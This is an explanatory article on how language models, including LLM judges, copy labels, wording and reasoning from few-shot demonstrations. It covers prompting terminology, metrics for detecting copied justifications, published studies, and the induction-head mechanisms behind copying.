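# When language models copy the reasoning of prompt examples instead of analysing the input

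## What does it mean for a model to copy a justification?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text a user gives it to continue is the prompt. A prompt can describe a task or show it through a few solved cases, each with an input and its answer, followed by a new case for the model to answer. When the solved cases also give reasons, the model will usually give a reason too. Sometimes it repeats or lightly rewords a reason from the prompt, which may have little to do with the new case. The text that a model or an example offers as the reason for an answer is its justification. A model copies a justification when it takes this text from an example instead of working it out from the new case.

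### Demonstrations and written reasoning

Researchers call a solved case in a prompt a demonstration. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, sorts prompts by how many demonstrations they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt typically had 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. "Few-shot" now mostly covers anything from one demonstration to about ten. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Any change in behaviour that the prompt causes is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the material stays in the prompt.

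Brown and colleagues noted that a model can pick up accidental regularities from demonstrations, but that without demonstrations it may not be able to tell what form the answer should take. Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, which doesn't specify what the table should include.

Chain of thought, which is a separate matter, means reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write such steps by including them in the demonstrations. One demonstration asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. An ordinary demonstration would give only the answer, 11, but the chain-of-thought version first shows that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such demonstrations, very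 large models wrote their own steps and solved many more word problems. Later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got similar steps without demonstrations by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

A prompt writer therefore chooses whether to include demonstrations and, independently, whether to ask for written reasoning, which gives four kinds of prompt. The percentages in the table are accuracies that Kojima and colleagues reported for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K. The few-shot prompts had eight demonstrations.

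| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No demonstrations** | Zero-shot prompt (MultiArith 17.7%, GSM8K 10.4%) | Zero-shot chain of thought (78.7%, 40.7%) |
| **Demonstrations** | Few-shot prompt (33.8%, 15.6%) | Few-shot chain of thought (93.0%, 48.7%) |

The scores are dated, but they show why the two choices need separate names. Reasoning without demonstrations improved this model's scores far more than demonstrations without reasoning did.

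Answer-only results for the left-hand column are harder to get from reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought by default. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of its main comparison because they could not answer directly. Newer models often have a setting that reduces or turns off reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes runs with reasoning effort set to "none" for GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus and to "low" for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The runs also used an instruction to give no explanation and a cap of 16 tokens (word fragments) on the reply. The answer-only label is approximate for the Gemini model, which may still have done some reasoning at the "low" setting.

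The literature uses these names inconsistently, which can mislead readers about what a paper compares. Wei and colleagues contrast "standard" with "chain-of-thought" prompting, and both include demonstrations. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still classes chain of thought as a few-shot method and treats the zero-shot form as a later development, but in *FLEx* (2026) the baseline called "Chain-of-Thought" is zero-shot. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares "zero-shot" with "few-shot", but all its prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the whole comparison falls in the right-hand column. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares conditions in the top row.

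A claim that chain of thought beats few-shot prompting may compare two prompts with the same demonstrations, or a prompt with demonstrations and one without. In the second case, both the demonstrations and the use of chain of thought change, so readers can't tell which made the difference. Studies such as *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) avoid this problem by testing prompts with and without chain of thought, each with and without demonstrations.

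The bottom right cell also does not show whether the demonstrations contain reasoning, which is the important distinction for copying. Demonstrations in a chain-of-thought prompt need not contain any. Zheng and colleagues gave their models bare pairs of input and output and asked for reasoning about the new case only. A model given such a prompt may copy an answer from the demonstrations, but it cannot copy a justification from them because they contain none.

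### Models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, classify or compare texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) writes this as R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the n texts being assessed, C is the context, P_θ is the model with weights θ, and R is the result. With n = 1 the judge assesses a single text, with n = 2 it compares a pair, and with more it ranks a list. C may include demonstrations, and R may include a written rationale. When both are present, the judge can copy reasons given in the demonstrations into its own rationale.

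*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists demonstrations among the common ways to prompt a judge, and safety among the qualities people use judges to assess. Safety judges can also run with or without reasoning, and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares safety classifiers in both modes, including in a zero-shot setting.

Some judge prompts contain no written reasons for the model to copy. In the video question-answering pipeline described in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), each demonstration consists only of a question, the correct answer, a generated answer and a yes-or-no verdict. The proportion of "yes" verdicts can still affect which answers the judge accepts.

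When a judge writes a reason, it matters whether the reason comes before or after the verdict. Ye and Durrett (2022) tested both orders in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. If the explanation comes first, the model's answer can depend on it. If it comes after the answer, and the model always picks the most probable next token, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, although the explanations in the demonstrations still can. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated justification reflects what produced the answer. A reason that a judge writes after its verdict may still be a good reason for the verdict, even though it did not influence it.

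### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to label chatbot replies "safe" or "unsafe" and give a one-sentence reason. The prompt contains one demonstration, in which a user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home and the reply lists products and steps. The label is "unsafe", and the reason is that the reply "gives instructions that could produce toxic gas".

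The developer then submits a new case in which a user asks how to clean a bathroom. The reply recommends a single product and warns against mixing cleaners because some mixtures release toxic gas. The judge returns "unsafe", with the justification that the reply "gives instructions that could produce toxic gas".

That is false, because the reply tells the user how to avoid the gas. Both cases mention cleaning products and toxic gas, which could explain the error, since the old sentence would seem to fit the new reply if the judge considered only its vocabulary. But the output alone does not prove copying, because a judge with no demonstrations might have made the same mistake in much the same words. Copying is a claim about what caused the judge to give that reason, so showing it requires a comparison with what the judge writes when its prompt contains different demonstrations or none.

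### What a model can take from a demonstration

A model can copy at least four things from a demonstration: its format, its label, its wording and its line of argument. *Text and Patterns* (2022) divided demonstrations differently, into symbols, patterns and text, and changed one component at a time. The four-part division is more useful for justifications because a model can copy one part without the others, and copying only some of them does harm.

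Format is the shape of the output. If the judge in the example had answered "safe" and given a one-sentence reason about the warning, it would have copied only the format, as the developer wanted. Cheng and colleagues conclude that on mathematics problems, conveying the format is the main thing demonstrations still do for recent strong models. Part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations in their tests came from a scoring script that searched for the answer in the wrong place. After they corrected the script, prompts without demonstrations did as well or better in most settings.

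A model can also copy the form of its prompt examples without producing output that fits the new input. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) used a few-shot prompt to generate statements that should follow from, or contradict, a given premise. The statements matched the examples in length, complexity and sentence structure, but many were invalid for their own premise.

The label is the answer or verdict, here "unsafe". It is well established that models, at least older ones, adopt labels from prompt examples. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), demonstrations with wrong labels consistently lowered the classification accuracy of models from the GPT-2 to the Llama 2 generation. This is evidence only about answers, because a model can adopt a label and then write a new reason for it.

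The wording of a justification is easy to mistake for its substance. *DEFAME* (2024) presents a fact-checking system that writes a short ruling on each claim. Its developers added one demonstration to convey the expected style. This raised the rulings' score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word sequences shared with a reference text, from 18.72 to 25.37, which put the system ahead of models trained specifically on such rulings. The developers attributed the increase to the metric's sensitivity to particular phrases and did not claim that the explanations had become much better.

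The line of argument is the inference that connects the case to the verdict, such as "this reply tells someone how to make a toxic gas, therefore it is unsafe". The same argument can be made in completely different words. If the judge had written that "following this advice may release harmful fumes", it would have used almost none of the demonstration's words, but the argument would be the same and just as wrong. If it had written that the reply "gives instructions that could prevent toxic gas", six of the seven words would match, but the sentence would be true. An overlap score, which counts the word sequences that a justification shares with the demonstrations, would flag the true sentence but miss the false one that repeats the argument.

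There is some evidence that the content of example reasons matters, not just their presence. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that swapping reasons between demonstrations of the same task lowered accuracy only modestly in some settings, whereas using reasons from another domain lowered it consistently. It is hard to see why the domain would matter if models used the reasons purely as a template. However, the accuracy results don't show whether the models repeated those reasons in their own justifications.

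### When reuse is right and when it is a fault

Prompt examples are often meant to supply reasons for the model to reuse. If the developer's next case is another reply that explains how to make a poisonous gas, the sentence from the demonstration is the correct justification, and a judge model would do no better by writing an original one. Courts similarly reuse a reason from an earlier case when the same rule applies to the facts of the new one.

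Two studies show that this kind of reuse can help, though the evidence in the second is anecdotal. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that demonstrations with written rationales raised the average ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which chance scores 0.5, to 0.648, compared with 0.552 for zero-shot prompts without chain of thought and 0.563 with it. The predicted risk also rose most for patients with specific relevant histories, such as stroke and delirium, while the zero-shot chain of thought relied on broad markers like hypertension. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) gives a single example of the intended effect in a small model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The model reasoned badly about a harmful request and failed to refuse it when given a detailed safety code, but reasoned correctly when given a simple code and some illustrative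 cases.

A reused justification is faulty if it cites something that the input does not contain or ignores what decides the case. The first condition is close to what Ye and Durrett call factuality, which is whether an explanation is grounded in the input. They distinguish this from consistency, which is whether the answer follows from the explanation. The toxic-gas verdict is consistent, since a reply with such instructions would be unsafe, but it is not factual.

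Explanations that were consistent but not factual were common in their data. In a synthetic test, a model reads statements such as "Danielle is a student" and says who spends time with a student. When InstructGPT explained its answers after giving them, 95.2% of the explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. Every explanation followed the sentence pattern of the demonstrations. However, these figures measure ungrounded reasons, which need not come from a demonstration. In another of their tests, the model wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters instead of the 24 given in the passage, and the number 64 appeared elsewhere in that passage.

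The second half of the criterion is necessary because a reason can be grounded in the input and still not justify the verdict. If the judge had called the bathroom reply unsafe because it "mentions toxic gas", the reason would be true of the input but useless, because the verdict depends on whether the reply helps the user make the gas or avoid it.

### A correct verdict with a copied reason

In the bathroom case, the verdict and the reason are both wrong, so anyone who checks the verdict will find the error. But a false reason can also accompany a correct verdict. In a variant of this constructed example, the reply warns against mixing cleaners, then advises the user to take twice the permitted dose of a painkiller for the headache that the smell may cause. "Unsafe" is now the right verdict. If the judge's reason is again that the reply "gives instructions that could produce toxic gas",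 that reason is still false, but a test that compares verdicts with human labels will count the case as a success.

Models sometimes give right answers with bad reasons, although the following cases do not establish that the reasons were copied. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Zheng and colleagues found a much wider gap between answers and reasoning on MiniSCAN, where models must infer a translation rule from demonstrations. With chain of thought, the models answered 16.65% of the items correctly, but when the researchers tested stating the rule and applying it separately, the models got both right on only 5.32%. *TRACE* (2026) describes a classifier called Octopus that correctly labelled a prompt, a reasoning trace and a response as unsafe, but its explanations failed to identify the passages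 that made them unsafe.

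## How is copying measured, and how much has been found?

A false reason given for a correct verdict shows that something went wrong, but not where the reason came from. To find out whether a model copied it, a researcher has to compare the generated justification with those in the prompt, then estimate how similar they would have been without copying. The comparison takes a few lines of code, but the estimate is harder to get right because judges that assess similar cases tend to use similar words, whether or not a prompt example supplied them.

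### The overlap score and the swap baseline

The simplest measure is the overlap score, which is the share of a generated justification's word sequences that also occur in the demonstrations' justifications. For a justification J with m words, a set D of example justifications and sequences of n words, it is

O(J, D) = (number of n-word sequences in J that also occur in D) / (m − n + 1).

The denominator is the total number of n-word sequences in J. With n = 2, the score counts word pairs. It runs from 0, when no pair occurs in the examples, to 1, when every pair does.

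The safety judge from the constructed example can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose its one demonstration has the reason "The reply gives instructions that could produce toxic gas", and the judge writes the following about the harmless advice on cleaning a bathroom:

> The reply gives instructions that could produce toxic gas if someone mixes two ordinary bathroom cleaners in a closed room.

This justification has 20 words and so 19 pairs of adjacent words. Its first nine words repeat the demonstration, so the 8 pairs from "the reply" to "toxic gas" appear in both. None of the other 11 pairs appears in the demonstration, so the overlap score is 8/19, or 0.42.

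That number means little by itself, since many judges would begin with "The reply gives" in any case. A swap baseline estimates this ordinary similarity by comparing the same justification with demonstrations that were not in the prompt. Suppose the developer also has an unused demonstration with the reason "The reply gives advice that could lead to an overdose". The judge's sentence shares three pairs with it ("the reply", "reply gives" and "that could"), so the baseline is 3/19, or 0.16. The difference,

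O(J, D_shown) − O(J, D_unused) = 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26,

is the part of the overlap attributable to the prompt.

This attribution holds only if the two sets of demonstrations are otherwise alike. They should be the same size, because a larger set contains more word pairs and so will produce more matches by chance. They should also come from the same author or the same generating model, because otherwise the difference will partly reflect writing style.

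Subject matter is the hardest thing to match between the shown and unused demonstrations. In the example, "toxic gas" counts towards the difference of 0.26 because it occurs in the shown demonstration and not in the unused one. But the bathroom reply also warns about toxic gas, so the judge could have taken the phrase from there. Without that word pair, the difference falls to 4/19, or 0.21. The same correction would have happened automatically if the unused demonstration had also dealt with toxic gas.

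The score also depends on n. With n = 5, the judge's sentence contains 16 sequences, of which 5 occur in the shown demonstration and none in the unused one, so the difference is 0.31. Longer sequences filter out stock phrases like "the reply gives", but they are more sensitive to small changes in wording. If the judge had written "instructions which could" instead of "instructions that could", all five matches would have disappeared, while the word-pair score would only have dropped from 0.42 to 0.32.

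### Paraphrases and stock phrases

As noted earlier, word overlap misses a copied argument that has been reworded and flags a true sentence that reuses the demonstration's words. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this. For example, "Following this advice may release harmful fumes" shares no word pair with the demonstration and scores 0. The correct sentence "The reply gives instructions that could prevent toxic gas" scores 0.75, or 0.38 after subtracting the swap baseline. Both scores are higher than the corresponding scores for the false 20-word justification.

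An embedding-based score is meant to deal with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. Writing φ(J) for the embedding of the justification and φ(d) for that of one example justification d, the counterpart of the overlap score is

S(J, D) = max over d in D of cos(φ(J), φ(d)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. The maximum picks out the example that the justification most resembles.

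Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used a score of this kind for a different purpose, to measure how closely a model's output resembles its training data. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training text is public. They argue that overlap in word sequences drops to zero as passages get longer, even when a passage paraphrases its source, so counting shared sequences makes the paraphrase look original.

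They also needed a baseline, because raw similarity depends on the length and subject of a text, and their search method favoured some documents over others. They took human-written text on the same subject from outside the training data, found its median similarity to the training data, and divided the model's score by that median. A result of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training data as the human text. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued an existing document.

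For copied justifications, the swap baseline serves the same purpose as the human text, but it is subtracted, whereas Davydov and colleagues divide by theirs. Division would give 8/3, or about 2.7, in the constructed example. Ratios are risky with word pairs because the baseline is often close to zero, so a single extra match in the unused set can change the result greatly. With one matching pair in that set instead of three, the ratio would have been 8. Division is safer with embedding scores because they are usually well above zero for texts on the same subject.

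An embedding score would probably catch the sentence about harmful fumes. It may be worse at telling "could produce toxic gas" from "could prevent toxic gas", since the two phrases share a topic and almost all their words. A low score also doesn't guarantee quality. Davydov and colleagues point out that nonsense is trivially novel, so when they compared tasks, they kept only correct answers, or rewrites above a minimum quality score.

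### Checking the reason against the input

Similarity to the demonstrations can't show whether a reason fits the case, and that is what separates faulty copying from proper reuse. For this a researcher has to compare the justification with the input. Ye and Durrett did so in 2022 with a formula that looks much like the overlap score. For each sentence E of an explanation, they found the input paragraph P with the most words in common:

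V(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|.

Each sentence's score is the number of words it shares with the paragraph divided by the number of words in the sentence. The explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one ungrounded sentence is enough to make the explanation unreliable.

The researchers designed this measure as a warning sign for wrong answers, and it worked best where they could check explanations exactly. In their synthetic test about who spends time with a student, an explanation is factual only if both of its statements appear in the input. The researchers took the most probable of InstructGPT's top five answers whose explanation passed this check, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Comparing explanations with the demonstrations could not have produced this gain, because the false explanations followed the same sentence pattern as the true ones.

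In all four models that Ye and Durrett tested on this task, explanations written before the answer were more often factual, but less often consistent with the answer, than explanations written after it. For text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, 91.6% of explanations were factual and 85.2% were consistent when they came first, compared with 83.2% and 96.4% when they came last. This may be because a model that has already given an answer writes its explanation to fit that answer, which makes the explanation less accurate about the input. The models are old and each result comes from a single set of demonstrations, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or other demonstrations.

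A false reason can still share words with the input, and Ye and Durrett themselves call word overlap a weak signal. The judge's false sentence about the bathroom reply shares "toxic gas" and "cleaners" with the reply, so it would look partly grounded. A more direct test changes the fact a reason depends on and checks whether the reason changes too.

### A direct measurement on mathematical answers

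Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, compared generated justifications with those in the prompt. They came to it by way of another question, which was whether a model learns more from seeing wrong answers if the prompt also explains what is wrong with them. Each of their prompts had eight demonstrations, written in one of three ways:

- **Solutions only:** a mathematical question and a correct worked solution.
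- **Errors unexplained:** the same, plus a wrong solution to the question.
- **Errors explained:** the same, plus a justification that says where the wrong solution fails and how to correct it.

Older models supplied the incorrect solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the justifications. The researchers then gave the prompts to seven models: Llama 3 70B, WizardLM, Amazon's Titan Text and four versions of Cohere's Command R. In one task, each model had to write a short explanation and then label a new mathematical solution "wrong" or "correct", so the explanation could affect the label.

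The instruction came after the demonstrations and began "Now apply what you have learned". The researchers chose this arrangement to discourage text that merely imitated the examples' format, so any copying they found occurred despite it.

The labelling scores in the table are averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results. They are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the two labels and have a maximum of 100. The other two rows are based on a sample of 300 justifications from the GSM8K labelling task, 100 for each kind of prompt.

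| | Solutions only | Errors unexplained | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling answers, GSM8K | 63.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Labelling answers, ASDiv | 70.6 | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| Labelling answers, AQuA | 55.4 | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| Labelling answers, PRM800K | 46.8 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Labelling single steps, PRM800K | 45.8 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Word-pair similarity to the example justifications | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.152 |
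| Human rating of the justification (0 to 2) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

#### What the similarity figures show

Generated justifications were more similar to the example justifications when the prompt contained them. The other two prompts had no justifications to copy, so their scores of 0.086 and 0.093 indicate how much similarity arises without copying. A swap baseline serves the same purpose, but it compares one generated text with two sets of examples. Alazraki and colleagues instead changed the prompt and compared the resulting texts with example justifications that only one prompt contained.

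The errors-unexplained prompt is the better baseline of the two because it differs from the errors-explained prompt only in lacking the justifications. Adding the justifications raises the average similarity by 0.059, to about 1.6 times the baseline. The difference in the averages is clear but small in absolute terms. It can't be converted into a share of copied words, because the paper specifies word pairs but gives no formula for the similarity score. The paper also reports no spread around the averages.

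Alazraki and colleagues conclude that models tend to copy "the patterns" in the example justifications. These patterns might include the formulaic wording of the examples. Many begin by stating that "the error occurs" in a certain line, and several continue with "The incorrect part of this line is the calculation of". If a model reused this opening and then found the actual mistake in a new solution, its similarity score would rise even though it did exactly what the developer wanted. The published average doesn't show whether a model did this or attributed the error to the calculation because the examples had done so.

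The paper prints one justification from each kind of prompt for the same problem, about the number of fish in each of two aquariums. The solution being assessed defines x as the number of fish but never solves for it. The justification from the solutions-only prompt wrongly calls this solution correct and claims that it arrives at 14 fish, a number that appears nowhere in it. The other two justifications both point out that the final number is missing. They also both begin "The provided answer is incorrect because", although only one of the prompts contained justifications. In this case, the shared phrase can't have come from the example justifications, and a baseline has to remove stock phrases like it.

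#### Equal ratings beside lower labelling scores

Four annotators with expertise in machine learning rated the 300 justifications as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2), without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The order of the three justifications varied between questions. The annotators were told to consider only whether a justification correctly identified the strengths or weaknesses of the solution, and to ignore its length and formatting.

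The justifications from the two prompts with wrong answers received almost the same ratings, 1.01 and 0.98. Most justifications from the solutions-only prompt were poor. So once the prompt contained wrong and right answers side by side, example justifications made almost no difference to the quality of the model's own justifications.

On GSM8K, the source of the rated sample, all seven models scored lower at labelling answers when the prompt explained the errors than when it left them unexplained, by between 0.6 and 13.8 points. Averaged over the four datasets, the gap was 6.2 points. A developer who read only the justifications would find nothing wrong with the errors-explained prompt and might prefer it, without noticing that the labels had got worse.

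The ratings can't show whether the models copied, because the annotators were asked about correctness, and a copied sentence that fits the case should be rated correct. But if the models had often copied reasons that did not fit, the ratings for the errors-explained prompt should have been lower, and on average they were not. This is evidence against faulty copying being common in the sample.

The equal ratings are compatible with a small amount of faulty copying, but not with a large amount. A gap of about 6 points on GSM8K corresponds very roughly to six more wrong labels in every hundred. Even if the justifications for all six had dropped from good to poor, the average rating would fall by only 0.12, and chance differences between two samples of 100 could easily hide that.

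#### Is overfitting the cause?

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the example justifications constrain the models too much, and that the higher similarity "points to potential overfitting" as a reason for the lower scores. Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. Here no training takes place, but the models may similarly follow the eight demonstrations too closely to do well on new cases.

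This remains a hypothesis because the study measured similarity and labelling performance separately. It didn't test whether the justifications with the highest similarity also had wrong labels. That would be the obvious next step and would need no new model runs. A stronger experiment would reword the example justifications to be less uniform, without changing their content, and test whether the labels improve.

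Some of the paper's other results fit the hypothesis poorly. If copied justifications were the main cause, the errors-explained prompt should do worse mainly on tasks where models write justifications, but this is only partly true. The prompt also did worse when models had to solve a new problem (by 1.9 points) or correct a wrong solution (by 2.2 points), and neither task asks for a justification. When models had to label a single step of a solution, which does require a justification, the two prompts were only half a point apart.

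There are other possible causes. The errors-explained prompt is longer, and its justifications all describe mistakes, which might lead a model to look for mistakes even in the correct solutions it has to label. F1 scores alone don't show whether models more often labelled correct solutions as wrong or wrong solutions as correct. At least one of the example justifications is also inaccurate. In a problem about a box of donuts, it places the error in line 2 of the wrong solution, when the mistake is in line 3. A model that followed the examples faithfully could learn to be careless about where errors are.

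All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the similarity figures come from grade-school arithmetic. The figures show that example justifications can make a model's own justifications more similar to the examples, but they don't give a rate that can be applied to a current model or to a judgement about safety.

### Copied labels and copied numbers

Labels and numbers are easier to check for copying than justifications, because a model either repeats them or doesn't. Results on labels and numbers show how much a demonstration can influence an answer, but they can't confirm or contradict the 0.152 that Alazraki and colleagues found, because they contain no justifications to compare.

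Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, defines a copy rate for labels as the fraction of test cases in which the model's answer equals the label of the most recent demonstration:

r(K) = Pr[ŷ = y_K].

K is the number of demonstrations, y_K is the label of the last one, and ŷ is the model's answer. The measure needs no correct answers, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled cases.

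The models in these experiments take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when its prompt had no demonstrations. With one correctly labelled demonstration, its accuracy fell to 43%. It still gave valid labels, but 83% of its answers repeated the demonstration's label.

With four equally common categories, a model that never made a mistake would still match the last label in 25% of cases. The 83% is so far above this baseline that copying is the natural explanation, and the reported accuracy is consistent with copying. A model that gave the demonstration's label in 83% of cases could be right in about 25% of all cases that way, when the photograph belonged to that category. If the remaining 17% of its answers were all correct, its total accuracy would be 42%, almost exactly the reported figure.

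Rostami concludes that predictions echoing the last label account for almost all of the lost accuracy. This fits the result with one demonstration much better than the results with more. As the number of demonstrations grew, the copy rate fell to between 0.35 and 0.42, while accuracy stayed between 0.44 and 0.61. A model that repeated the last label in one case out of five, and was otherwise always right, would have a copy rate of 0.40 but an accuracy of 0.85. Most of the errors with more than one demonstration must therefore have another source. Some might be labels copied from earlier demonstrations, which this copy rate would not count.

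Eight of the 11 open models in the study were less accurate on this task with demonstrations, though the size of the drop varied widely. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, fell from 88% to 12% after four demonstrations and then partly recovered. Repeating the last label every time would have given about 25%, so repetition alone can't explain the drop to 12%. Such repetition is consistent with induction heads, parts of a model that continue sequences from earlier in the text.

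For a judge with two verdicts, the baseline would be higher and would depend on the cases. If 90% of the replies are safe and the last demonstration is labelled "safe", a perfect judge has a copy rate of 0.90. The copy rate is informative only if the developer changes the last label, keeps the cases the same, and counts how many verdicts change with it.

Numerical answers are less likely to match an example by chance. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which models estimate physical quantities from measurements taken in experiments on materials. Most questions include three examples with answers. In one question, the examples give values of 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts for a property called the Fermi energy, and the model must estimate it for a fourth dataset. If the model answers 8.01, the match with the third example is very unlikely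 to be a coincidence.

In preliminary tests, Wong and colleagues noticed that models sometimes repeated the answers from the examples instead of analysing the new data. They don't name the models or say how often this happened, so the observation shows only that copying occurs. In response, they changed the benchmark so that no correct answer matched an answer in the examples. Otherwise, some copied answers would have counted as correct, which is the same problem as a correct verdict with a copied reason.

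### Uniform sentences

An easy indirect test for copying is to check whether a model's outputs become more like one another, as they should if it copies from the same demonstration every time. This test doesn't require access to the demonstrations, but one experiment shows why it isn't reliable.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, asked 36 models to write a sentence using four given words in a specified order, and tested all 24 orders of each set of words. In one condition, the prompt included an example that paired the words "apple, place, tree, pick" with the sentence "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick". That sentence works for any four words in any order, so a model's best strategy would have been to copy it and replace the words.

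The demonstration made the 24 sentences that each model wrote for a set of words more similar to one another. On a measure of shared word sequences with a maximum of 100, GPT-3.5 rose from 23.6 to 35.7. But most models also became worse at the task, which is hard to explain if they were copying the template. The share of GPT-3.5's sentences that contained all four words in the right order fell from 34.1% to 24.3%. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the few models that clearly improved, from 74.4% to 87.8%.

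The number of distinct sentences helps explain this. The template produces a different sentence for each order of the words, so a model that always copied it would never write the same sentence twice. Llama 3.1 405B rarely did, with 99.4% of its sentences distinct. For GPT-3.5, the share of distinct sentences fell from 76.2% to 59.5%, so it more often wrote the same sentence for several different orders, which it couldn't have done by copying the template.

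Sakai and colleagues report that models frequently departed from the example's pattern and wrote natural-sounding sentences instead, which they attribute to patterns learned in training. So a demonstration can make a model's outputs resemble one another without making them resemble the demonstration. If a judge gives nearly the same reason for every case, an overlap score is worth computing, but the similarity could also come from the judge's usual phrasing.

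## Why do models copy from the examples they are shown?

When a model acting as a judge repeats the reason given in a demonstration, it may have copied that reason from the prompt. Or the demonstrations may only have shown it what kind of task it faces, and it would often give that reason in such a task anyway. Researchers have located parts of models that copy and measured how strongly demonstrations influence answers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single tokens, labels and short phrases, so applying it to whole justifications requires some inference.

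### How a model continues a repeated phrase

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head attends to the tokens it takes the most information from. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type of head, called an induction head, that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

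The constructed safety judge shows how this could carry a phrase into a new justification. The demonstration's reason is "The reply gives instructions that could produce toxic gas", and the judge has begun its reason for the harmless bathroom advice with "The reply gives". If each word is one token, the next word comes about as follows:

1. While the model processes the demonstration, a head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "instructions" now holds the information that "gives" came just before.
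2. The model reaches the second "gives", the last word of the unfinished reason. In a later layer, the induction head searches for a position with a matching record and attends to "instructions".
3. The head adds to the raw score, or logit, of "instructions" as the next word.

If the model writes "instructions", the same steps make "that" more likely to come next, then "could", "produce", "toxic" and "gas". Each copied word sets up the next match, so a shared opening is enough to start the copying. Demonstrations that teach the judge the format of a reason often supply that opening too.

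Induction heads work for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning. The head would therefore raise the scores of the words "produce toxic gas" whether or not they are true of the new reply. Other parts of the model also add to the scores, drawing on the content of the bathroom reply. If they add more to "advice" than the induction head adds to "instructions", the chain of copying does not start.

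The evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, switching off one head at a time and measuring what changed. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. For large models their evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test on somewhat larger models. Without any induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

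Models presumably acquire these heads because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so copying often gives the right next word. But the ability to copy develops separately from general fluency. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 162 million parameters and found that its overall prediction error levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but its ability to copy random sequences from the prompt did not jump until about 15 billion.

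### Copying a meaning in other words

Token-by-token copying can't explain a judge that writes "may release harmful fumes" after a demonstration about toxic gas. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept induction heads" that could help to explain it. These attention heads copy a whole word or name at once, even if it consists of several tokens. They attend to the word's last token, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

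To find these heads, the researchers used words such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They ran the model on one prompt where the word had already occurred and on another where it had not. They then copied a single head's activity at the position just before the word from the first run into the second, and measured whether "ax" became more probable. Because "ax" is two tokens after that position, a head that raises its probability must carry more than the next token.

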